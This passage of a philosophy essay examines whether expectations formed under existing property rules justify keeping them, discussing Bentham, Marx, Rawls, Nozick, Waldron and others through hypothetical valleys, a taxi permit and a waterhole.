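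In England, Marx wrote, landowners enclosed common fields and evicted the peasants, and Parliament then punished those who became vagrants. Under a short-lived law of 1547, anyone who denounced a man for refusing to work could take him as a slave. In the Scottish Highlands, the Duchess of Sutherland's agents drove about 15,000 people off their clan's land between 1814 and 1820 to make room for sheep. Marx traced other fortunes to the slave trade and to the plunder of the Americas and India.

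If Marx was right, many of the secure expectations that Bentham admired replaced older ones that landowners and Parliament had destroyed. A peasant who grazed a cow on the common had expected to keep doing so, and his father probably had too.

Historians still dispute how many English labourers lost their living through enclosure, and how much colonial plunder contributed to industrial investment. Even if Marx was broadly right, his history doesn't show which present owners hold stolen wealth, so Bentham's warning against punishing all proprietors for the crimes of some applies. But Marx used the history to discredit the story that capital came from thrift, not to demand that the commons be returned to the peasants' heirs. His main objection to capital, like Thompson's, was to workers' present dependence. In the first valley, where the owners' grandparents bought the land fairly, Marx's history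 would be false, but the 900 tenant families would still have to accept the owners' terms.

According to Kaswan, Thompson's cooperators debated a group of Benthamites led by the young John Stuart Mill in London taverns in 1825, and the historian Gregory Claeys traces the word "socialism" to those debates. Mill later moved some way towards his opponents' views. In the *Principles of Political Economy*, he argues that human laws and customs determine how wealth is distributed, so a society can change the distribution by changing them. He adds that the laws of property have never yet conformed to the principles that justify private property.

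Mill wrote that if he had to choose between communism and the society around him, where the largest shares went to people who had never worked, the difficulties of communism would be "as dust in the balance". But he thought it fairer to compare communism with private property under better laws, and he did not decide between the two.

Mill argues that because nobody made the land, the principle that people should own what they produce does not cover it. The state may therefore alter or end landlords' rights when the public interest requires, but it must pay them the value of what they lose. On this view, owners have a claim against sudden loss but no claim to keep the rules as they are. Mill had moved away from Bentham, whose argument treated these as a single claim. Compensation deals well with owners' disappointment, but it does less for Thompson's mechanic, because full payment leaves the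 landlord as rich as before and taxpayers have to fund it.

### Replies to the socialist version

The economist David Ricardo argued that insecure property harms the poor most. He favoured giving more people the vote and was answering the fear that poor voters would divide up the property of the rich. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *David Ricardo on how “insecure tenure” of property rights harms the poor*, he says that employment depends on how much capital a country has, how well people distribute it, and above all each capitalist's conviction that he will keep what he gains. Removing that conviction, he argues, would wipe out half of the country's productive industry and be "more fatal to the poor labourer than to the rich capitalist himself". Ricardo thought that nearly everyone, however poor, could see this.

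The mechanism is plausible. A capitalist who stops investing can live on what he has, while the labourer he would have hired may have nothing. But Ricardo calls the point self-evident and offers no evidence that half of industry would disappear. Thompson is no more careful when he predicts that well-informed workers who kept their whole product would produce four or perhaps ten times as much with half the labour.

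Ricardo's reply is strongest against sudden or open-ended redistribution, which Thompson also opposed. It is weaker as a defence of the existing distribution, since workers who owned capital would also want it to be secure. If labourers starve when owners lose confidence, they are as dependent on the owners as Thompson said they were.

It is also hard to say what each worker produced. Suppose two people weave ten yards of cloth a day on a loom that neither can run alone. Each can say that all ten yards depend on him, and measured this way, their contributions add up to 20 yards. The people who built the loom, dug the coal and taught the weavers their trade also have some claim to a share. Thompson can't use market wages to settle the division, because he thinks hunger distorts them. His rule on products also gives nothing to children or to people too ill to work, and it leaves open who counts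 as a producer, a question that AI systems could make harder.

Thompson's solution was to stop dividing the product by contribution. He proposed voluntary communities of 500 to 2,000 people who would own their land, workshops and houses in common and share the produce equally. Kaswan explains that the community as a whole would then have security in what it made. Each member would have an equal claim and an equal say.

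This removes the problem of measurement, but it also changes the rule. A weaver who makes twice as much cloth as her neighbour no longer has a personal right to the extra cloth, only a vote on what happens to it, and the others may outvote her. Thompson can reply that she joined voluntarily, but that is a good answer only if she can leave easily and take something with her.

The early communities did not last. Kaswan cites an estimate that people founded more than 250 cooperative societies in the British Isles between 1826 and 1835, but few got far beyond the planning stage. New Harmony, which the reformer Robert Owen set up in Indiana, survived less than three years, and Orbiston in Britain survived about three. Thompson left most of his estate to found a community, but his sisters contested the will and the lawsuit used up most of the money. The British movement grew quickly from the 1840s,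 after it gave up on self-sufficient villages and began running cooperatives as businesses.

These failures count heavily against Thompson's prediction that cooperative communities would eventually displace competition. They are weaker evidence about what owners may fairly keep, because several had causes unrelated to sharing. Orbiston's founder died early. Ralahine, in Ireland, lasted from 1831 to 1833, and Kaswan thinks it might have lasted longer if its founder had not gambled. The founder owned the land the members farmed, so the community ended when he lost his fortune.

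## The egalitarian version: expectations created by unjust rules

Ralahine's members lost their farm because their landlord legally owned the land. Egalitarians start with the rules that determine who owns what, and they deny that the expectations people form under those rules can justify keeping the rules.

### The circularity charge

Bentham thought that expectation "follows with undeviating obsequiousness the finger of the law" (quoted in Alexander Brown's *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, 2017). If he was right, an expectation can't justify the law that produced it. The tenants in the first valley, whom the law kept from buying land, could raise this objection.

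Suppose a law reserves all the fishing in a bay for ten families. The families come to count on the catch, and they object that opening the bay to others would upset their plans. Had the law opened the bay from the start, 200 families would now be counting on the catch, and they could make the same objection to closing it. The argument supports whichever law is in force, so it does not help in choosing between the two.

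The charge has limits, though, because the ten families' disappointment would be real whatever caused it. Giving up smoking is likewise unpleasant, even though the smoker only needs cigarettes because he smokes. The families' disappointment therefore counts against changing the law, even if their expectations are no evidence that the law is good.

Suppose opening the bay would add 3 units of happiness a year, while disappointment and alarm would subtract 60 units once. A legislator who counts disappointed expectations as a harm of change will open the bay if he looks more than 20 years ahead, but one who takes expectations as proof that the closed bay is right never will. Waiting does not by itself reduce the harm, because the ten families' children will grow up expecting the catch too. As Bentham recognised, announcing the change well in advance might reduce it.

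### Rawls and just institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) avoids the circle by judging the rules before the expectations they create. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that a just society gives everyone the same basic liberties and a fair chance at desirable positions, and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. These principles apply to a society's main political and economic institutions, which he calls the basic structure. People who do what just institutions encourage acquire legitimate expectations that others must honour.

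Matravers (2017), in *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment*, gives the example of a brain surgeon's high salary. On Rawls's view, neither her talent nor her hard work gives her a claim to it. Society has a reason to attract people into brain surgery and offers the salary to do so. She is entitled to the salary because she accepted that offer.

Rawls's theory therefore protects expectations more than it may seem to. A just government can't cancel the surgeon's salary just because another distribution looks better this year. This helps Rawls answer Robert Nozick, who objected that any state committed to a pattern of shares would have to interfere constantly in people's dealings.

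In 1975, the philosopher Allen Buchanan raised a difficulty for Rawls. A state might encourage people to train as medical technicians and later scrap the scheme because it has found a better way to help the worst off. On Buchanan's reading of Rawls, the old arrangement becomes unjust as soon as the new information arrives, and the trainees' expectations then lose their legitimacy. The trainees have done nothing wrong, but their plans are ruined. Brown doubts that Rawls was committed to this view, since Rawls said that a just background makes expectations legitimate but never said that it was the only thing that could.

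### Pre-tax income as a baseline

*The Myth of Ownership* (Murphy and Nagel 2002) makes a similar argument about tax. Many taxpayers assume that their gross income is theirs and that the state takes some of it. Murphy and Nagel reply that property rights come from laws and conventions, of which the tax system is a central part. Pre-tax income therefore has no moral significance of its own and cannot serve as the baseline for judging a tax.

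Suppose the surgeon earns £100,000 and pays £30,000 in tax. Without taxes there would be no courts to enforce her contract and perhaps no hospital to employ her, so she would not have £100,000 if the state left her alone. If the hospital instead paid her £70,000 tax-free, she would have the same money and no sense of loss, so the apparent £30,000 loss depends on which figure appears at the top of her payslip.

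This argument removes an objection to redistribution but doesn't show how much redistribution there should be. Murphy (2005), in *Book symposium*, holds that people should judge the whole system of economic and legal institutions by how well it secures values such as liberty, welfare and equality. Being able to plan is part of welfare, so someone who accepts Murphy and Nagel's view can still care about expectations. But she can't treat present holdings as a neutral baseline and insist that every change to them be justified.

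*Property Wrongs* (2003), a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that Murphy and Nagel credit government with what individuals achieve through spontaneous and cooperative exchange. The objection is partly right, because governments are not the only source of property. Indigenous peoples in North America held land under their own unwritten rules before any colonial state existed. But custom alone could hardly settle who owns the shares in a company or the debt on a house. A custom can also be as unfair as a statute, and the circularity charge then applies to it too.

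### When every society is unjust

Matravers points out that no actual society has fully just rules. If expectations count only under a just basic structure, then no expectation has ever counted, and a widow relying on her pension has no better claim than a monopolist relying on his profits. The theory is meant to settle who gets what, but it would give no guidance in any actual society.

The opposite view, that every expectation counts if the authorities announced the rule properly, is no better. Matravers recalls that the Oxford philosopher John Mabbott punished members of his college for missing chapel, although he disliked the rule, because they knew it and had broken it. If the announced penalty had been burning at the stake, nobody would think the announcement made it proper.

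Matravers concludes that people must judge such expectations case by case. He suggests that those arising from violations of basic rights carry no weight, whereas ordinary political rules can create reasons even in an unjust state. He gives the example of a black protester whom the police disable at a demonstration against apartheid, and who then expects weekly disability payments from the apartheid government. There are overwhelming reasons to pay him, but the main one, that he might otherwise starve, would be just as strong if he had expected nothing.

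For Murphy and Nagel, post-tax holdings also lack any special authority if the rules are unjust. This does not entitle the state to seize whatever it likes, because a careless seizure could leave the whole system worse. But an owner who wants to keep his land has to defend the rules that gave it to him, because pointing to his title deed only restates those rules.

### Five tests and a taxi permit

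Philosophers have proposed several tests of which expectations deserve respect, and one case shows how much those tests differ. In 1980, a city gives permits to its 1,000 existing taxi drivers and bars anyone without a permit from the trade. The drivers lobbied for the limit, and it serves no public purpose. Fares rise, and each permit earns its holder an extra £10,000 a year. In 2020, a newcomer uses her savings and a loan to buy a permit from a retiring driver for £200,000. The city then proposes to license every competent driver, which would leave her permit with no resale value.

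The extra £10,000 is a 5% return on her £200,000. If she could have earned the same elsewhere, she has gained nothing from the privilege, because the profit went to the retiring driver. The economist Gordon Tullock called this a "transitional gains trap", in which the present holders make no special profit but lose heavily if the privilege ends.

| An expectation deserves respect if… | The buyer's expectation |
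|---|---|
| it rests on law | Passes for the right to drive; doubtful for the limit on rivals |
| its content is just | Fails, on the natural description |
| the basic structure is just | Fails, as it would in any actual society |
| the authority behind it is legitimate | Passes until the city lawfully changes the rule |
| the government is responsible for having created it | Depends on what the city did |

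The legal test seems to favour her because her permit is valid, but the permit gives her a right to drive a taxi, which she will keep after the reform. She will lose her protection from rivals, which no law promised would last. Bentham would still count that loss, because he cared about what people in fact expect. Brown objects more fundamentally that the test does not explain why an expectation deserves more respect when it is based on a law.

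Whether her expectation was just depends on how one describes it. She expected to profit from keeping other drivers out of work, which is unjust, but she also expected an ordinary return on her life savings, which is legitimate. A judge could therefore reach either result by choosing which description to use.

If the test requires the basic structure to be just, an innocent buyer of a bad privilege fails it along with everyone else in the city, including the passengers and the nurse who expects her wages on Friday. The test therefore cannot identify what is special about the buyer's case.

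The authority test comes from Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) and their later work on climate policy. The buyer meets it at first, because an elected council created the permits within its powers, but the same council may lawfully abolish them. In Brown's account of the theory, when a legitimate government cuts the carbon emissions it allows, people can no longer legitimately expect to emit as much as before. The buyer is therefore protected only until the council votes to abolish the permits. If the council had exceeded its legal powers in making the promise she relied on, English courts would not recognise her expectation, though Dutch courts might.

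On Brown's own test, an expectation about an agency's conduct is legitimate if, and only if, the agency was responsible for creating it after taking charge of the matter. If the city assured buyers that the number of permits would stay fixed, it created her expectation on purpose. If officials knew that the limit was about to end and kept registering sales without a warning, they created it by negligence. But if every permit carried a clear notice that the city might issue more, she took the risk herself. The limit's 40-year duration alone would entitle her at most to a fair procedure, such as a hearing before the change.

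Trafford Council in England knew for about a year that a woman was using public care money to employ her son, against its policy. It did nothing, then stopped the payments with four weeks' notice. An ombudsman found that mother and son had a legitimate expectation, and Brown explains the finding by the council's failure to warn them. By contrast, a European court rejected a claim by Italian investors in Greek government bonds. The European Central Bank had made only general statements about the bonds and had said plainly that it lacked the power to control what happened to them.

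Brown's test fits the taxi case best because it separates buyers whom the city misled from buyers who took a known risk. But it applies regardless of whether the expectation is just. If officials had assured planters that their slaves were safe property, the planters' expectation would be legitimate. The same would be true of settlers whom a government invited onto land taken from others. Brown replies that the duty to honour such expectations is only provisional and that a pressing public interest can override it, though he thinks a "residue" of legitimacy remains.

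Quigley (2023), in *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, finds this too generous. A thief may reasonably believe that he has got away with a stolen car, but his plans deserve no weight. For Quigley, an expectation is legitimate when the holder did nothing wrong in forming it or building a life around it. This lets people rely on moderately unjust rules, since they have to plan under the laws they actually live with, but it excludes slaveholders, who should have known better. The taxi buyer's expectation would probably count as legitimate under this test.

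Quigley applies the idea to American homeowners who oppose new housing near them. Public policy supports their 30-year mortgages, gives them tax relief on the interest and lets them influence local building rules, so it encourages them to plan on their neighbourhood staying much as it is. He says that their claims are limited and may lose, but also that it would be odd to make a claim of this kind, based on stability alone, for renters, because renting avoids commitment to a place. An egalitarian will notice that the state subsidised one group's long-term plans and not the other's. If a plan has standing because the state encouraged it, past favours to owners become a reason to give them further consideration, and a would-be tenant who could never afford to move in has no plan to weigh against theirs.

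The price the buyer paid raises another doubt about her innocence. If buyers thought there was a 5% chance each year that the city would lift the limit, a permit would sell for about £100,000 instead of £200,000 (£10,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05)). A buyer who paid the full £200,000 therefore expected the privilege to last, or expected the city to pay her if it ended. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar whose work Adler discusses in *Legal Transitions* (2003), argues that relief for the losers weakens people's incentive to anticipate desirable reforms. A guarantee to later buyers would also have doubled what the first drivers could charge for a permit they got free. These points don't make the newcomer a wrongdoer, but they give a government reason not to promise such protection in advance.

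### Green's doubts

Fergus Green, a political theorist, thinks legitimate expectations are the wrong basis for deciding what the state owes people who lose from legal change. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules* (2019), he examines the main theories on this question and finds that they tend towards extremes, where the losers either bear all their losses or are fully protected, by keeping their old position or receiving full compensation. He proposes weighing reasons of well-being and fairness directly. These reasons vary in strength and can favour the old position or the reform. The result is usually a policy that gives people time and help to adapt, as with workers in a coal industry that climate laws are closing down.

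He has since added two objections. The first is that a promise rests on an understanding between two people, but a general law applies to millions of strangers, and it is hard to find such an understanding between the legislature and a particular citizen. The second is that many theories of legitimate expectations do not require anyone to have expected anything. Calling a person's claim an expectation gains it the sympathy people feel for someone whose hopes have collapsed, even though the claim rests on some other ground.

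The taxi case largely supports his view. Suppose that an investment fund bought 50 permits on the same day as the newcomer, at the same price and with the same information. None of the five tests distinguishes the fund from the driver. Yet most people would worry far more about the driver because of the effect on her well-being, since she may lose her home. Fried (2003), in *Ex Ante/Ex Post*, goes further and doubts that most changes in the law give losers a compelling case for relief on grounds of fairness or welfare.

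Still, the notion has some use. If the city lied to the fund about its plans, it wronged the fund, however rich the fund's investors are. Green can count that as a reason of fairness with little loss to his theory. But expectations then matter only in the few cases where a government has misled somebody, while the security principle requires that nearly every owner have a claim.

### Hume's reply

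People disagree about what is just, which authorities are legitimate and who misled whom, and they disagree most when their own property is at stake. This disagreement weakens all these tests, and a defender of present holdings can exploit it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) based his account of property on this disagreement.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume grants that it would be better if everyone had the things that suited him best. But he argues that a rule requiring this would start endless quarrels, because each person would judge in his own favour. When people first form a society, the natural solution is for everyone to keep what he already has. Hume makes the same point about merit in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), arguing that rewarding it could not produce a definite rule, because merit is so hard to see and people so readily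 find it in themselves.

This is the best answer to the charge that present holdings are arbitrary, because it accepts the charge. Britain's rule that cars keep to the left is arbitrary, but drivers avoid collisions because they all know it. Hume even concedes that inequality often takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. He rejects enforced equality because differences in skill and effort would soon upset it, and only constant, intrusive policing could restore it.

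The reply proves less than a defender of Bentham needs. Plenty of rules work without agreement on merit. A 20% tax on large inheritances requires a valuation, but no one has to decide whether the heir or the public is more deserving. A known, steady rate keeps the peace just as well as having no tax. Hume's argument counts against letting each person act on his own theory of justice and against letting officials redistribute by judging character, but it counts much less against a general change in the law.

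The owners are also not clearly the present possessors. In both valleys the tenants plough the fields every day, while the owners may never set foot in them. The owners count as possessors only under the property law that is in dispute.

Hume himself thought that the rule of giving property to its present possessor was useful only when a society first forms, and that applying it after that would rule out restitution and reward every injustice. He held that other rules should settle later disputes, including first occupation, long possession and inheritance, and that property should otherwise change hands only when the owner consents.

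### Starting from here

That last condition is central to the work of the American economist James Buchanan (1919–2013), not to be confused with Allen Buchanan, whose argument concerns Rawls. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he insists that any reform must begin with existing rights: "We start from here". He denies that this defends the status quo, and says that almost everyone would privately prefer some other arrangement. But he argues that the state can enforce only existing rights, because no others exist yet. He also says that people need predictability to plan, and that this is compatible with change through known rules.

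Buchanan uses a numerical example to show why owners might agree to give something up. Without law, A has 10 units of goods and B has 2, after what they spend on fighting and defence. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later, A comes to think they are now equally strong and a return to fighting would leave them with 6 each. He may then accept a new division of 13 and 9, because he would rather hold a smaller share securely than risk the whole agreement. In a large society, the state may become reluctant to enforce a division so far from the real balance of strength.

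This account plausibly explains why rich people sometimes support reform, but it doesn't fully answer the egalitarian. A offers B two more units because B has become dangerous. On this account, A would have no reason to offer anything if B had grown weaker. The second valley's tenants face a government that the conquerors set up, so they might not get a better offer for a very long time.

Buchanan's approach also favours a rule of unanimity for constitutional change, which critics say privileges the status quo. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* distinguishes two complaints: that existing arrangements need fewer supporters than any alternative, and that the people who like them can block everyone else. The article replies that the critics need an account of legitimacy that does not depend on agreement, and that Buchanan doubted anyone could supply one.

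The demand is fair, and Rawls's principles would not satisfy a sceptic who rejects them. But agreement is not a neutral measure either, because what a person will accept depends on what happens if she refuses, which depends on what she already owns. If a landlord and his tenant fail to agree, he goes on collecting rent and she goes on paying it. Their agreement can show that the terms are legitimate only if someone first justifies the positions from which they bargained, so the circularity charge applies again.

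### How long the deference should last

Hume shows that people need a settled rule and should not break it whenever they think of a better one. Buchanan adds that reformers need a route from the present arrangement to the new one. Neither point is a reason to defer to present holdings for ever, and both lose much of their force once there is a fairer rule that is just as clear and a recognised way of adopting it.

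The proposal that owners keep what they have until people can agree on a fairer rule leaves open who has to agree. In either valley, if every family must consent, the 100 owning families can make provisional deference permanent by refusing. If a bare majority is enough, the 900 tenant families could vote to take all the land tomorrow, and Bentham's warning about alarm would apply in full.

A standard between these is more defensible. The new rule should be general, so that it does not single out unpopular owners. Owners and tenants should both have a real voice in making it, and it should start late enough for people to change their plans. The owners' objections deserve an answer, but their refusal to agree does not by itself prove that no fairer rule is available, since they profit from refusing. Delay also harms the tenants, who keep paying rent under the disputed rule while the discussion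 lasts.

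## Wrongful taking and the passage of time

The tenants in the second valley can object to the owners' title by saying that the land belonged to their grandparents and the owners' grandparents stole it. They need no new theory of fair shares to say this. The complaint is awkward for defenders of property because it relies on property rights. The stronger those rights are, the worse it was to take the land, and the stronger the case for rectification.

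### Nozick's three principles

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) gave strong property rights their best-known modern defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, and thought the state should do little more than prevent force, theft and fraud. His theory of who may own what has three principles:

1. Acquisition: a person may come to own something that nobody owns, as long as this does not leave others worse off.
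2. Transfer: an owner may sell a thing, give it away or leave it to heirs, and the recipient then owns it.
3. Rectification: when someone has broken either of these rules, somebody must put the resulting holdings right.

On this theory, people are entitled to what they hold only if every step by which it reached them was just. The second valley's owners therefore have no entitlement, however settled their plans are. Someone who bought a farm from them last year at a fair price has none either, because the seller had no good title to pass on.

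Nozick left his account of how to rectify past injustice unfinished. He asked how far back a society must go and what the descendants of wrongdoers owe to the descendants of victims, and he said he knew of no thorough treatment of such questions. He suggested estimating what people would hold now if the injustice had not happened, weighting each possibility by its probability. Suppose a family's farm was stolen and is now worth £100,000. Without the theft, there is a 50% chance that the heirs would still own it, a 20% chance that they would have sold it and have £50,000 left, and a 30% chance that they would have nothing. The heirs' claim is therefore £60,000.

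Often nobody has the records for this kind of calculation, so Nozick tentatively suggests a rule of thumb. He assumes that injustice generally leaves its victims worse off, and that the poorest people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants. The state could then approximate rectification by making the worst-off group as well off as possible. This is close to Rawls's principle for economic inequalities, which Nozick attacks elsewhere in the book. Nozick thinks it would go too far to introduce "socialism as the punishment for our sins", but he allows that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a while.

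The rule of thumb depends only on who is poor now, so it would treat the two valleys alike, just as the security principle does. In the first valley, it would take land from people who owned it by Nozick's standards. The rule makes sense only where the history is lost, and in the second valley everyone knows it. Still, a defender of present holdings cannot simply appeal to strong property rights, because under Nozick's version of them a government might have to redistribute a great deal.

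### Counterfactuals and fading claims

*Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, makes the most influential case that time can weaken a claim to stolen land. Waldron, a New Zealander descended from settlers, does not deny that settlers took land wrongfully. His *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004) cites an official tribunal's finding that the British acted unconscionably in acquiring most of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribe. The British paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, about a tenth of a penny per acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres.

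In the 1992 article, Waldron attacks the kind of calculation that Nozick proposed, which requires predicting what the original owners would have done with their land if it had not been taken. The evidence for such predictions is poor, but Waldron's deeper objection is that a choice settles who owns something only if a person actually makes it. A man who would gladly have sold his car last week still has a complaint if a stranger drives it away and leaves the money on his doorstep. Likewise, a guess that the family would have sold the farm does not settle who should own it today.

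The argument is less effective against a simple demand for return. The victim of a bicycle theft can ask for the bicycle without proving what he would have done with it in the meantime. Courts also estimate an injured person's lost earnings despite the uncertainty, rather than awarding him nothing. The difficulty of establishing counterfactuals therefore counts mainly against large sums calculated across several generations. To resist the return of the land itself, Waldron has to show that the old title has lapsed.

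He does this by asking why anyone should have a right to a particular thing. He thinks the best reason is that people build their lives around what they control. Theft wrecks their plans. But a family that lost its farm 80 years ago has had to find another living, and the farm no longer has the same place in its life. The family's reason for wanting that farm, rather than something of equal value, has weakened.

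On Bentham's reasoning, dispossessed people keep some claim for as long as they hope to return. Waldron is stricter. He accepts that people may yearn for lost land and even organise their lives around a campaign to recover it, but he thinks this gradually becomes different from the attachment of people who use the land every day. He concedes that this may seem harsh. It is harsh mainly because the thieves forced the family to find another living, and its success in doing so now weakens its claim.

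Another premise of the argument is that one livelihood can replace another. Harrison (2021) notes in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that many indigenous groups regard certain lands as part of the group's identity, so members who live comfortably elsewhere may still have lost what mattered most to them. In the second valley, the appeal to daily use even supports the tenants' claim, because they still work the fields their grandparents owned.

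### The waterhole

The victims' claim may fade over time, but that does not show that the takers' holding is just. *Supersession* is the stronger view that changed circumstances can make an unjust holding just, so that its holder no longer has to return it.

Waldron imagines several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F unjustly forces its way to group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it, while keeping its own to itself. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except G's. Waldron argues that F's members now have a right to drink there, because G would have had to let them in even if they had never trespassed.

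To illustrate the change, suppose each group has 50 people, and each person needs one barrel of water a day to survive and two to live comfortably. A working waterhole yields 120 barrels a day.

| Stage | Yield of F's waterhole | F takes from G's waterhole | Left for G | Is this just? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 120 | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| After the invasion | 120 | 60 | 60 | No |
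| During the drought | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |

F takes the same 60 barrels before and during the drought, and only F's alternatives change. Nozick could hardly object, because he wrote that a waterhole's owner may not charge whatever he likes if all the other waterholes in the desert dry up.

Waldron then considers a harder case, in which F's members could have walked to another waterhole if they had stayed at home, but the invasion has left them too far away. He responds to the objection that the invaders deserve no water by pointing to their infant children, many of whom would die on the walk. The children have done nothing wrong, so their need counts even though the invasion helped to produce it.

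Waldron sees New Zealand in much the same way. Its population is about 20 times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the millions of New Zealanders who are not of Māori descent have nowhere else to go. He accepts that they may owe apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects the idea that land and authority should simply revert to those who held them in the 1840s.

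The example proves that supersession is possible. But F gains only a share of the water, not ownership of the waterhole, and its members should go home if their own waterhole refills. The political theorist Timothy Waligore calls this kind of supersession dormant, because the old claim can revive, and distinguishes it from final supersession. The thirst of F's children is also more like the needs of New Zealand's nurses and farm labourers than the interests of a family with a vast sheep run.

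Supersession is therefore a poor substitute for the security principle. It replaces the question of who took the land with that of how everyone now living there should share it. A fair division among the second valley's 1,000 families might let the owners stay and farm, but it would probably not leave all the land to 100 of them.

### Where expectations enter

The waterhole example does not depend on expectations. The drought could come a week after the invasion, before anyone in F had grown used to the water, and F's members would be just as thirsty. Expectations matter elsewhere in Waldron's writing, but readers can easily give them more weight than he does.

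| Waldron's argument | What it depends on | Role of the occupants' expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say what would have happened otherwise | Choices that nobody made | None |
| The victims' claim has faded | The victims now live by other means | None |
| Need has superseded the injustice | The occupants have nowhere else to go | None |
| Attachment has superseded the injustice | The occupants' attachment grows while the victims' declines | Central |
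| A new balance of power has settled ownership | People agree to stop fighting over what each side holds | They follow from the agreement |

In the 1992 article, Waldron also says that people organise their lives around their possessions, so upsetting their expectations "is bound to be costly and disruptive". This is Bentham's point about disappointment. By itself, it gives a government reason to be careful but does not give the occupants a title.

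Waldron went further in 2004, arguing that an occupant's attachment to land has some moral importance of its own, even if the occupant drove someone else out. Otherwise, he reasoned, attachment could not strengthen the claim of a person who was there first. This does not follow, because attachment might count only when it begins innocently, just as a signature counts only on a genuine contract. The argument is more persuasive for the occupants' children, whose attachment did begin innocently.

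Waldron, following Bentham, adds that if a government wrongly protects stolen holdings, people will come to rely on them, and at some point continuing to protect them may be the only right course. He sees this mainly as a reason for governments to refuse protection from the start.

The argument from power comes from Hume's account of how property begins. Waldron notes that it falls slightly outside his thesis, because on that account nothing is unjust until people have agreed to respect one another's possessions. The argument also leaves people who seize land no grounds to complain if the other side tries to seize it back.

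### Taking and waiting

Many critics object that supersession rewards anyone who takes land and holds it long enough. Suppose settlers would have to spend £300,000 to seize a district. A generation's use of it is worth £200,000, and permanent possession is worth £1 million. If their descendants will certainly have to give it back, the seizure is worth only £200,000, which is less than it costs. But if the victims' claim lapses after a generation, and the settlers have a 30% chance of lasting that long, the seizure is worth £440,000 on average (0.3 × £1 million + 0.7 × £200,000).

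Waldron replies that the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice, and that changes in circumstances may make an injustice worse. He adds that people should stop an unjust seizure while it is happening, or reverse it as soon as they can. The prospect of supersession gives them no reason to wait, and may make prompt action more urgent. If circumstances really have changed, he thinks that denying people what justice now requires in order to deter future thieves is like hanging an innocent man to deter murderers.

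The advice to act promptly is sound, but it only helps if somebody is able to follow it. In the second valley, the conquerors set up the government, so the tenants' grandparents had nobody to appeal to while their claim was recent. The comparison with hanging is strongest where the occupants' need is desperate, because turning thirsty children away would be unjust no matter what it deterred. It is much less clear that a government wrongs settlers by disregarding an attachment they formed after a plain warning.

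Waldron wrote the 2004 article partly to test his thesis on an ongoing dispute. He considers Israel's settlements in the territories it occupied in 1967 unjust, and finds that they do not meet his conditions because the settlers live within a day's walk of Israel and have a right to return there, though he allows that this could change. He thinks that driving Israelis out of Israel itself would be catastrophically unjust because they have nowhere else to go. He leaves open whether Palestinian refugees still have a right to return.

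### Whose expectations count

Margaret Moore, a political theorist, gives expectations a larger role than Waldron does, but she limits what they can justify. People make friends, find work and plan their lives in a particular place, under customs they share with their neighbours. She argues that this gives them an interest in staying that is strong enough to support a right not to be expelled. Their expectations explain why they have this right where they live rather than elsewhere. She excludes expectations that offend against basic justice, so the slave-owners whom Parliament compensated would have had no claim. Expectations also cannot justify a claim to more than a fair share, so an aristocrat who is used to hunting foxes across a great estate is not entitled to keep it on that basis.

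The right Moore defends is narrower than the protection Bentham offered. It would let the second valley's owners keep living there, but would not guarantee them their rents or all their fields. It would also have protected the farmers whom the owners' grandparents expelled, because Moore counts expectations based on unwritten custom as well as those a state creates. She allows that wrongfully expelled people can have a right of return, though time and changed circumstances may affect it.

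Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, is more favourable to present holders. He thinks Waldron neglected legitimate expectations, and that they strengthen the case for supersession. Citizens formed their expectations over a long history, and the state stabilised them through its institutions. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, reports Loewe's conclusion that these expectations should take precedence over historical claims for the return of territory.

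The state that encouraged these expectations is often the same state that took the land. Its assurances made it reasonable for a farmer to rely on his title, but it does not follow that the victims of the taking should bear the loss. If both sides have a fair complaint, the state could leave the farmer where he is and compensate the victims itself.

Waligore argues that Moore's approach unduly favours settlers' expectations over those of the Indigenous people they displaced, who had also planned to stay. Moore hopes that well-designed institutions could reduce the incentive to take land and wait by changing what settlers expect, but Waligore thinks this fails. It is hard to see who would give settlers a credible warning when their own government registers their titles.

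Waligore also criticises American courts for reviving the expectations of earlier settlers. In *Unjustifiable Expectations*, Tweedy describes how the federal government took land from tribes, gave some of it in parcels to individual members and sold most of the rest to non-Indian settlers. The government has since repudiated the policy, but Tweedy argues that the Supreme Court's decisions have reinforced its effects for decades.

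The Oneida Indian Nation met similar reasoning in New York. It bought back parcels of its former reservation in the city of Sherrill and claimed it owed no local property tax on them. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled against the Nation by eight votes to one, partly because the Oneidas had waited so long and other residents had formed "justifiable expectations". Yet federal courts had not agreed to hear a land claim like theirs until 1974.

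An appeals court later rejected the Oneidas' much larger land claim. According to Doctrine of Discovery, an advocacy website, the court held that judges may bar ancient claims that would disrupt settled expectations, and applied this rule even to a claim that did not seek possession of the land. Waldron's argument would not support extending the rule to such a claim, because paying the Oneidas money would not have left any family without a home. In an earlier test case, they had won about $57,000 from two counties without any such disruption.

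### Wrongs that have not stopped

The Canadian legal scholar Douglas Sanderson rejects all three of Waldron's arguments, about counterfactuals, fading and changed circumstances. He answers that governments are still committing wrongs against indigenous peoples, and that Waldron treats these wrongs as if they were over.

Suppose that during the drought F's members set up a council to ration the waterhole and let only themselves vote. The drought entitles them to drink, but not to govern G. Harrison, drawing on the philosopher Cara Nine, similarly argues that returning fields to their former owners might ruin the people who now live on them, whereas returning the authority to make laws for a region need not threaten anyone's survival. A claim to self-government may therefore outlast a claim to exclusive ownership.

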